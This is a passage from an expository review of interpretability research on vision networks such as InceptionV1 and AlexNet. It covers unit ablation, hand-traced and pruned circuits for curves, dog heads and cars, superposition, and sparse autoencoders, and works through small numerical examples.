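Removing a group of units tended to reduce accuracy most for the categories that activated those units most (the correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57). Activation was therefore a reasonable guide to what a group was used for, whereas a single unit's selectivity was only weakly related to the overall damage from removing it. Removing the face units from earlier layers also weakened the response to faces in a later one, which suggests that the groups in different layers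 form a chain.

The group names still need careful interpretation. ImageNet has no face category, and the categories most affected by removing the face units included several dog breeds, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects and padlocks. The groups were also large, and in one layer 35.7% of the units belonged to one of the four groups. The relationship between activation and damage was almost as strong (−0.54) when the researchers removed only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces, but this is still evidence about groups of units.

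*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar separation in a model that handles several kinds of input. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face identification, while suppressing units for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect on it. When the researchers instead pushed 15% of the face units towards their response to faces, the model reported a face for nearly every image. Together, these results are stronger evidence than removal alone, which might simply disrupt the model.

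Another way to guard against general disruption is to choose the comparison units carefully. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) examined channels that seemed to help the network recognise objects at different sizes. The researchers compared these with random channels, keeping only those whose removal did roughly as much damage, or more, at normal size. When they resized the images, they found small but consistent differences between the two groups.

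Some groups of selective neurons have little effect. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of images, and found neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise. The researchers restored 36 of these neurons, which should have improved the reconstruction if they were responsible for the harm speckle does to it, but the reconstruction got no better.

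## Reading the weights that build curve, dog-head and car detectors

Removing a unit can show that a network depends on it, but researchers have to read the weights to learn how the network computes the unit's activation. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Distill series on InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that this is possible. Although they had expected the connections between units to be messy, they found structures they could follow, many of them symmetrical. Their main examples are circuits for curves, dog heads and cars.

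### How to read a weight

The weights of the edge filter described earlier are easy to read because its inputs are pixels. Deeper in the network, we can't interpret a weight of 0.3 between unit 237 in one layer and unit 447 in the next unless we know what the two units respond to.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah divides the work into understanding all the units and then understanding the weights between them. He compares this to reverse engineering a computer program, with feature visualisations as the variable names.

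Once both units have names, the sign of the weight between them is informative. Activity in the earlier unit raises the later unit's value if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A convolutional layer connects each pair of units with a grid of weights, called a kernel, with one weight for each relative position. The kernel therefore shows where the earlier unit's pattern has to appear.

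Take an invented unit for cars, with one input unit for windows and one for wheels. The window kernel is 3×3, with +1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom. The wheel kernel is the same upside down, and the bias is −3. If each pattern gives an activation of 1 at two neighbouring positions wherever it appears, the car unit's values are:

| What the image shows | From windows | From wheels | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
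|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels above windows | −2 | −2 | −7 | 0 |
| Windows at the top, no wheels | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wheels at the bottom, no windows | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The unit activates only when both patterns are in the right arrangement, so it won't respond to a house or a bicycle. Someone who had the kernels but not the patterns' names would know only that the unit responds to A above B.

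If a unit is misnamed, any circuit that includes it will be misread. If the "wheel" unit responded to any dark disc, the car unit would also respond to a window above two dark plates, and we couldn't tell this from the kernels. The doubts about naming units from their top photographs or synthetic images therefore apply to circuits too.

Some units have no single right name, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. They call such units a major challenge for their approach.

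Many units in InceptionV1 come after a bottleneck, where a layer of 1×1 filters mixes the channels into a smaller number before 3×3 or 5×5 filters act on the result. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together to get one kernel per pair of units. This ignores the ReLU between the two steps, as they acknowledge, so the kernels in the essay's diagrams are approximations. Suppose one unit with an activation of 2 excites a bottleneck channel through a weight of +1, and another with an activation of 3 inhibits it through a weight of −1. The channel outputs max(0, 2 − 3) = 0, but without the ReLU it would output −1.

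### Curves built from smaller curves

The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied most closely are in mixed3b, an early layer. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They form a family, each preferring a different orientation.

Curve detectors get their input mainly from line detectors and less sophisticated curve detectors in earlier layers. The kernel connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation has strong positive weights arranged in a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or close to zero. This makes sense because a long curve consists of many short ones. At each point along the long curve, the early unit adds to the later unit's activation if it detects a short curve running in the right direction.

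Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the whole curve. A unit for curves that bulge upwards is therefore inhibited by small curves that bulge downwards. The early detectors also respond weakly to curves that bend the wrong way, while the mixed3b detectors do not, so the negative weights may cancel these responses.

If the early detector and the later unit have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the later unit, which Olah and colleagues call equivariance. A researcher who understands the weights for one orientation can therefore predict those for the others.

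### Separate pathways for dogs facing left and right

ImageNet's categories include about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for telling them apart. One circuit spanning four layers detects dog heads. Its first three layers have one set of units for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in the last layer respond to heads facing either way.

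The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified version. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right. The left-facing unit outputs max(0, L − R), the right-facing unit outputs max(0, R − L), and the final unit adds the two:

| Evidence | Left-facing unit | Right-facing unit | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3, R = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| L = 1, R = 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| L = 3, R = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

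The final unit is active when one kind of evidence clearly outweighs the other, but not when both are equally strong. Olah and colleagues therefore say that the circuit behaves partly like an exclusive or (XOR), a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

The kernels suggest that InceptionV1 responds to how a dog's parts are arranged, not just to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, units for a head with a neck receive positive input from head units only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, which allows the snouts to meet at the same point. This account is incomplete, because parts of a head also influence the final units through routes that bypass the two pathways.

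This reading of the weights gives a testable prediction that removing a unit for right-facing heads should cause errors on animals that face right. Olah reports this result for the unit that responds to a right-facing head and neck. It is better evidence than an ordinary ablation because the weights were used to predict in advance which images the network would get wrong. Its strength depends on how many left-facing animals the network also got wrong.

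### A car signal that ends up in dog units

The real car unit is number 447 in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of the network. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes how Olah's group found the unit's circuit. The group identified the unit from its feature visualisation, then looked for the three units in the previous layer with the largest weights to it. These respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. As in the invented example, the kernel for windows is positive at the top and the kernel for wheels is positive at the bottom.

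The next layer has no comparable car unit. The network spreads the car signal over several units that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it leaves more units free for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which of the two is present.

The circuit has a unit for cars alone, and the network then mixes that unit's signal with others. The network can therefore probably separate cars from dogs, even though the later units respond to both. Someone who looked only at the later units' top photographs might label them dog detectors and miss the cars.

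### Seven arguments, and which of them apply to dog heads

Olah and colleagues knew that many researchers doubted whether units have meanings at all. They chose curve detectors partly because these lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and units for ears or cars, which are more controversial. They gave seven arguments that the units really detect curves:

| Argument | Result for curve detectors | Use for a dog-head unit |
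|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Synthetic images that activate the units contain curves | Easy |
| Photographs | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected orientation, and moderate ones from imperfect or slightly rotated curves | Easy |
| Drawn images | Curves activate the units only near the right orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly | Requires a 3D model of a dog's head |
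| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit's activation falls and that of the next in the family rises | Laborious |
| Construction | The incoming weights describe a method for detecting curves | Possible if the input units have reliable names |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected | Possible if the later units have reliable names |
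| Hand-written weights | Weights set by a person produce similar units | Requires hand-written versions of the earlier layers |

The essay does not make the qualification about names and earlier layers in the last column. Olah and colleagues concede that some of the methods take a lot of effort for high-level units, but they say the three arguments based on circuits remain easy to apply. They are right that the incoming and outgoing weights are easy to read, since a program can display them for any unit, but such a reading is less reliable for a dog-head unit than for a curve detector. Only a few layers separate the curve detectors in mixed3b from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every input back to something simple. A dog-head unit gets its input from units for snouts, eyes and fur, and the researcher also has to show that those units are named correctly.

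Dog-head unit 409 in mixed4b shows why high-level names are harder to establish. The photographs that activate it most are of dogs' heads, but Olah notes that it could be detecting snouts with a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. He rejects both because the synthetic image combines snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head. This is a sensible use of the method, but it relies on people reading such images correctly, which Zimmermann and Borowski's covering test gives reason to doubt.

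Drawn images are among the best evidence for curve detectors because they test for misses as well as false alarms. A researcher who draws a curve knows it is there, and can vary its radius and orientation while keeping everything else the same. No formula generates every possible image of a dog. A 3D model covers different viewing angles, but not every breed, lighting condition and background.

Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that curves cause the units to respond, that each unit responds to its own orientation, and that any other cause of activity must be rare or weak. Even for curves, they do not rule out a rare secondary role.

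Their claim that the family covers every orientation needs some correction. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the known ones and were not apparent from single units. The original account was still right about the units it described.

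### Curve detectors written by hand

Building a mechanism is a good test of whether someone understands it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network to detect curves without training it. Olah, who made the first version, had called it a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of how it works, without copying its code.

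A short Python program set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, around 50,000 parameters. The first layers detect edges. Later layers combine edges into short lines, short lines into longer lines and small curves, and these into the curves that the final units detect. At each stage, the weights are positive where a smaller shape lies along the tangent of the larger one. The program can be short because the same rule, rotated, gives the weights for every orientation.

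Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of curve detectors by showing both synthetic curves. The hand-written units approximated the ones in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust because they lacked the originals' ability to handle different colours and textures.

The match is good evidence that the method Cammarata and colleagues describe is enough to detect curves, because it would be hard to write working weights from a vague or badly wrong explanation. The match alone does not prove that InceptionV1 uses this method, since two programs can give the same answers in different ways. But the hand-written weights also resemble the network's own strongest weights, which makes it much more likely that the network uses the method.

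Drawn curves are also an easier test than photographs, which contain shadows, patterns and clutter. A stricter test is to replace the original units in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and count how many photographs the network then gets wrong. The trouble with colours and textures gives some reason to expect a loss of accuracy, and suggests that some of the connections the simple account leaves out are useful.

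### The weights left out of the diagrams

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, object that a diagram of the car circuit with three inputs leaves out all the unit's other connections. They ask what justifies choosing these three, and how much of the unit's original response would remain if they were its only inputs. They add that explaining a car unit by a wheel unit still leaves the wheel unit, one layer earlier, to be explained.

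Olah and colleagues had conceded much of this in Distill. In arguing from how curve detectors are built, they write that there are "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of". They say they found no sign of a second cause of activity, but they also describe a long tail of smaller connections to other features.

Whether a long tail of small weights matters depends on whether their contributions add up or cancel. The layer below the car unit has 512 units. Suppose that, at one position in one photograph, the wheel, window and car-body units each add 5 to the car unit's value, for a total of 15, and the other 509 units each change it by 0.05. If all these small contributions are positive, they add up to about 25, more than the three large ones together. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1 in either direction. The sizes of the individual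 weights aren't enough to tell which is the case.

Another Distill article, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, addresses the suspicion that the examples were hand-picked. Readers can click on any unit to see its weights to the 50 units it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next, so they can look for untidy examples themselves. The article doesn't settle the question about small weights, because it shows only each unit's strongest connections.

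### Pruning a network down to one unit's circuit

Hamblin and colleagues developed a method based on their objection. They choose a unit and remove as many of the kernels that lead to it as they can while keeping its response to photographs roughly the same. The remaining kernels, all the way back to the pixels, form the unit's circuit. They don't retrain the network afterwards, so the circuit contains only connections that the network already had.

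Trying every combination of kernels would take far too long, so they give each kernel a score and keep those with the highest. Their preferred score is

score = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the output of the kernel at one position and f is the activation of the chosen unit. The derivative measures how much f changes for a small change in a. Multiplying it by a gives an estimate of how much f would change if the kernel's output dropped to zero. If f rises by 2 for each unit of a, and a is 3, the score at that position is 6. A kernel with large weights can still score zero if its input is inactive or if nothing it affects reaches the chosen unit.

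They tested the method on AlexNet, VGG-11, InceptionV1, ResNet-18 and a version of AlexNet trained to keep many of its weights near zero. In each network they extracted circuits for 60 randomly chosen units. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the relevant kernels and calculated the correlation between each circuit's activations and the original unit's over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In every network, choosing kernels by scores based on derivatives preserved the unit's responses better than choosing them by the size of their weights.

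They then extracted circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of the specially trained AlexNet. With half of the kernels removed, the correlation was still above 0.99 for every unit. Once only about a fifth of the kernels remained, results varied a lot between units. Some units kept their pattern of responses even with 0.1% of their kernels, but others lost it much sooner, so a small circuit accounts well for only some of the units.

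The most extreme example in the paper is unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Of the 12,864 kernels leading to it, 13 are enough to produce highly correlated activations, and all 13 fit in one diagram. The unit's feature visualisation alone looks misleadingly complicated, but the thickest connections in the diagram detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre of its receptive field.

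A high correlation shows that a circuit preserves the unit's pattern of responses across photographs, but not that it could replace the unit without disturbing the rest of the network. If a circuit always outputs a tenth of the original activation, the correlation is 1, but the next layer would receive values ten times too small. Hamblin and colleagues chose correlation because rescaling can recover the original values.

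### Splitting a unit's circuit into parts

Hamblin and colleagues used the same method to look for the connections behind a unit's response to particular images. The unit, in the specially trained AlexNet, responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If terriers and cylinders share some hidden visual feature, a circuit that preserves the response to one should also preserve the response to the other.

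As the researchers removed kernels, the circuit for terriers lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the circuit for cylinders did the reverse. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer but diverged after that. As a control, they split the images at random into two mixed groups and extracted a circuit for each. These circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked equally well for both groups. The unit therefore seems to combine two separate computations, as Olah and colleagues had argued for units that respond to cats and cars.

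Hamblin and colleagues also examined an apparent circle detector in AlexNet, using drawings of quarter-circles. The circuit they extracted for a single arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for an arc at a different angle behaved the same way and shared few kernels with the first (intersection over union below 0.1). This fits the idea that networks assemble circles from curves. Drawings of right-angled corners lowered the unit's value, and separate circuits again accounted for different angles. The unit's selectivity for circles thus depends on negative weights as well as positive ones.

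### Finding the circuit for a concept

Rajaram and colleagues start from a set of example images instead of a chosen unit. Their method works in three steps:

1. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, multiply the earlier unit's activation by the derivative of the later unit's response with respect to it, and average the result over the examples.
2. Choose a fixed number of units in each layer with the highest total scores.
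3. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again according to how strongly units are connected to those already selected in neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

They gave the method 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and allowed it five units in each of three layers of InceptionV1. It found the car unit, its three inputs, and other car-selective units in all three layers. The hand-made circuit was therefore correct in what it included, but it left out several units with a similar role.

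To test whether such circuits affect the network's answers, Rajaram and colleagues trained InceptionV1 further on composite pictures. Each picture combined photographs from two ImageNet categories, such as a sports car and a loafer, and the network had to identify which of 20 pairs, made from 10 categories, it showed. The researchers then blocked the circuit for one category and checked which answers changed. After they blocked the sports-car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every pair that included a loafer, as one would expect if the circuit carried the concept of a sports car and little else.

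They also blocked units chosen in other ways. Olah's group had chosen the inputs to the car unit by their large weights, but blocking the units with the largest weights made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did blocking random units. Blocking the units with the highest activations had a larger effect, but still less than blocking those the new method had chosen. The result shows that large weights alone are a poor guide to what a network's answers depend on, but it does not invalidate the car circuit, since the new method found the same four units.

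*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision transformers, adds a possible reason. It divides concepts with large weights into those that are often active together with the concept they connect to, which it treats as causal, and those that rarely are, which it treats as spurious. Similarly, a large weight between a car unit and a unit that is almost never active in photographs of cars contributes very little to recognising cars.

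### How much of a network a circuit needs

A circuit for a complete category can require far more than 13 kernels. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units. On a test of how well a circuit can stand in for the original network, the median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so if each weight counts as a connection, 5% is still three million, too many for anyone to read one by one.

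The images used to extract a circuit also limit what it can explain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits tested only on sample images with circuits that have a mathematical proof of how they behave when the image changes slightly. In its traffic-sign examples, the two circuits in each pair are about the same size. When the image is altered slightly to fool the network, the circuit based on samples shifts its emphasis to other parts of the sign, while the proven circuit hardly changes. The pairs were chosen to illustrate this contrast, so they don't show how often circuits based on samples fail, only that a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour on the sample images and still differ from it on images that look almost the same.

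## Features spread over many units

The research described so far treats the single unit as the basic part of a network, but training does not require each feature to have its own unit. Later layers use weighted sums of a layer's activations, so the information about lamps could lie in a particular mixture of fifty units as easily as in one. Such a mixture is a direction, like the random ones in the 2018 ablation study. A single unit is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for all the others.

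### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the focus on units a year before the lamp study appeared. The usual search ranks images by one unit's activation. They ranked images by a random mixture instead:

score(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + …

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared single units with random directions, which are sums of the activations of a layer's units, each multiplied by a random weight. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, the images that scored highest on a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. In the digit network, for example, digits with a loop at the lower left tended to score highest on one random direction. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole, and that single units have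 no special status.

If a random mixture passes the top-image test, passing it is poor evidence that a unit is special. But Szegedy's group judged the images by eye and did not quantify the results. Almost any direction might also look coherent because similar images tend to produce similar activations in late layers, so if one image scores highly, others like it probably will too.

### Rotating the axes

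In *Network Dissection*, the paper that introduced the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted matched concepts instead of judging by eye. They randomly rotated the axes of a layer, which replaces its units with an equal number of mixtures of those units, all at right angles to one another. If random directions are as meaningful as units, the number of matched concepts should stay about the same.

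Two units are enough to show what a rotation does. Suppose unit a responds to lamps and unit b to beds. Rotating by 45° gives

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

| Photograph shows | a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Bed | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Lamp and bed | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Neither u nor v is a lamp detector or a bed detector, but a and b can still be recovered from them, because a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. If the next layer's weights include this conversion, the network's outputs stay the same.

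Bau's group rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of concepts that matched at least one direction fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it, so a network can learn to use rotated activations almost equally well.

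The test is good evidence that AlexNet's units match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. It also helps to explain what Szegedy's group saw. For heads, Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top image patches looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best unit's, which could not be seen from the top images alone.

However, the test compared units only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether a carefully chosen direction would match a concept better than any unit does. The alignment between units and concepts also doesn't seem necessary for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the units matched considerably fewer concepts. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate the axes of its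 internal representations during training.

### Units with several meanings

Ordinary training also produces polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated concepts. One example is the InceptionV1 unit mentioned earlier, unit 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues conclude that it detects these separately rather than through some subtle visual feature they share, because the unit's synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. A dog-head unit that responds to heads facing either way is not polysemantic, since it responds to two views of one kind of object.

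*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in a fully connected layer whose synthetic image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. The optimisation often produced the same image regardless of where it started. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues found a unit in a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

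### Three features in two units

Olah and colleagues explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. An invented layer with two units, u₁ and u₂, shows how this could work for three kinds of object. A lamp sets the two activations to (1, 0), a boat to (0, 1) and a cow to (1, 1). If a photograph shows two of these objects, their activations add up. Three units in the next layer then recover the objects:

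lamp = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

boat = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

cow = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

| Photograph shows | u₁ | u₂ | Lamp | Boat | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp and cow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat and cow | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp and boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both hidden units are polysemantic, since u₁ responds to lamps and cows and u₂ to boats and cows. If a photograph shows only one of the three objects, the next layer identifies it correctly. If it shows a lamp and a cow, the cow signal is twice as strong as it should be. If it shows a lamp and a boat, the network detects a cow and misses both the lamp and the boat. These errors are called interference.

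Interference between features that share units matters more when the objects they represent often appear together. If each of three objects appears independently in one photograph in 100, only about 1% of the photographs that show any of them show more than one. If each appeared in half of all photographs, 57% would. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare and seldom coincide, as Olah and colleagues suggest for the car signal that InceptionV1 spreads over dog units. Larger layers also have more room for such features. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, and any two of those interfere only slightly.

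The clearest demonstrations come from tiny networks. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained a one-layer ReLU network on artificial data with few features present at a time, and found polysemantic units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, concludes that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations.

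A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, though. In the rotation example, u and v each mix lamps with beds even though there are enough units for both. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* mentions work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic units can arise incidentally, from noise or a training penalty, without a shortage of units.

If features are spread over many units because there are too few units, wider layers should have cleaner units. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but the units matched many more concepts. This fits a shortage of units, although a larger set also has more chances to match something. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have reached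 the limit of what it can separate, or that more concepts would not have helped it recognise scenes.

### Combinations chosen for a concept

Fong and Vedaldi made the comparison that the rotation test leaves out, between the best single unit for a concept and a direction chosen for it. They used 682 concepts that people had outlined in photographs. As in Network Dissection, each unit marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A program then learned weights for the units and marked every pixel where

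w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … > 0

Here m₁ is 1 where the first unit is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and so on for the others. The program learned the weights on one set of photographs, and the researchers scored the results on another. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they report how often the combination did at least as well as the best single unit:

| Layer | Share of concepts |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% |
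| conv2 | 86.8% |
| conv3 | 84.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% |
| conv5 | 75.7% |

Combinations of units scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in AlexNets trained without labels. Most kinds of concept required only a few units. In conv5, performance peaked with 16 units for objects, 8 for parts and materials, and 128 for colours.

A single unit outperformed a learned combination of units for about a quarter of the concepts in conv5. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these concepts either had fewer than 100 examples, too few to learn reliable weights, or covered less than 1% of an image on average. These failures reflect how the combinations were trained more than how the network stores the concepts.

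Some of the combinations' advantage probably comes from the scoring. The fixed threshold keeps a single unit's score low for very common concepts, such as colours, but a combination can mark every position where any of several units is active. This may be why colours needed so many units. The IoU in this study is also calculated only on photographs that contain the concept. A combination for dogs would therefore lose nothing by marking cats in photographs without dogs, so a high score does not make it a reliable dog detector.

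Single units still matter in this account. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units that matched the concept better on their own also tended to receive larger weights. But one unit can serve several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5, for example, responds to the torsos of farm animals and helps mark sheep, horses and cows.

The learned weights also show which concepts the layer represents in similar ways. Fong and Vedaldi compared the directions of different concepts' weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The closest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When they subtracted "green" from "grass", the result was closest to "earth", but the cosine was only 0.22, so this is at best a loose analogy.

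All these directions were learned by a program trained on labelled examples. They show that a weighted sum of units can locate dogs better than one unit can. Finding out whether AlexNet's later layers use the same weighted sum would require intervening on the network or examining its weights.

### Finding directions without labels

Fong and Vedaldi's method finds directions only for concepts that someone has outlined. A sparse autoencoder needs no outlines or concept names. This second network takes a layer's activations at one position, x, and turns them into a longer list of feature activations, f. It then uses f to produce an approximation of x, written x̂:

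f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Each column of V is the direction of one feature. The original network stays fixed while training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise a loss. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the standard form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with few features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length, or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the feature activations smaller.

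In the lamp, boat and cow example, suppose the autoencoder has learned all three directions, each with a length of 1, and receives the activations (1, 1). It can reproduce them exactly with the cow feature alone, at an activation of 1.41, or with the lamp and boat features, each at 1. The penalty is 1.41λ in the first case and 2λ in the second, so training favours the cow feature. This is correct for nearly every photograph with these activations, but wrong for the rare one that shows a lamp and a boat. The autoencoder can't tell that photograph from one of a cow, because interference makes their activations identical.

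Gorton applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1 in the 2024 study that found the missing curve detectors. The program sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, choosing strongly active positions more often because much of a typical photograph is background. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had units. To check what a feature responds to, Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, not only those that activated it most.

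The evidence for the new curve detectors is stronger than a set of photographs would provide. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done with units. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others filled the gaps between them.

The autoencoders also separated some mixed units. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder for this layer seems to split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Unit 359 in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the two single-curve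 features grew stronger.

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples without a systematic count. The autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b also covered only one of each layer's parallel branches, which have filters of different sizes. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on a single branch therefore misses the parts of features that lie in other branches.

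Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which lie deeper in the network. These autoencoders cover whole layers and keep only the 32 most active features at each position, instead of using a sparsity penalty λ. In mixed4b, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left and animals facing right, which are closer to objects than curves are. Units in the 5×5 branch mainly carry these features. Both connect to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which connects to features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs.

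This resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues identified from single units, but it uses features instead of units. It suggests that circuit analysis can continue in layers where polysemantic units hinder it. But Bozoukov, like Gorton, presents examples rather than a full catalogue. Neither paper reports how many animals or curves in photographs its features miss, or how often the features respond to something else. Gale's objection to butterfly units would apply equally to a direction named after its most striking images.

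### Splitting units without changing the network

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, so an explanation based on its features leaves out part of those activations. Some recent methods instead split a polysemantic unit into several units without changing the network's output.

Hesse and colleagues look for units that matter to at least two ImageNet categories. For each category, they calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributes to the unit they are examining. If the cosine similarity between the two patterns of contributions is below 0.5, they treat the unit as polysemantic. The similarity was 0.47 for the clock and cauliflower unit, number 1660 in the layer before the output.

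Suppose the unit's value is p + q + r, where p comes from inputs that matter mainly for clocks, q from inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers and r from everything else. Hesse and colleagues replace the unit with three new ones, with values p + r, q + r and r. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(p + r) + (q + r) − r = p + q + r

The result is exactly the original value, so nothing changes for the rest of the network. The researchers did this for every unit in the layer that met their definition and tested the new units on photographs they hadn't used for the split. These are the average activations as a percentage of the original unit's:

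| Photographs from | First new unit | Second new unit | Third new unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The split therefore works well for the cases it targets, which are limited to pairs of concepts from different labelled categories. Hesse and colleagues expect the method to suit later layers better than earlier ones.

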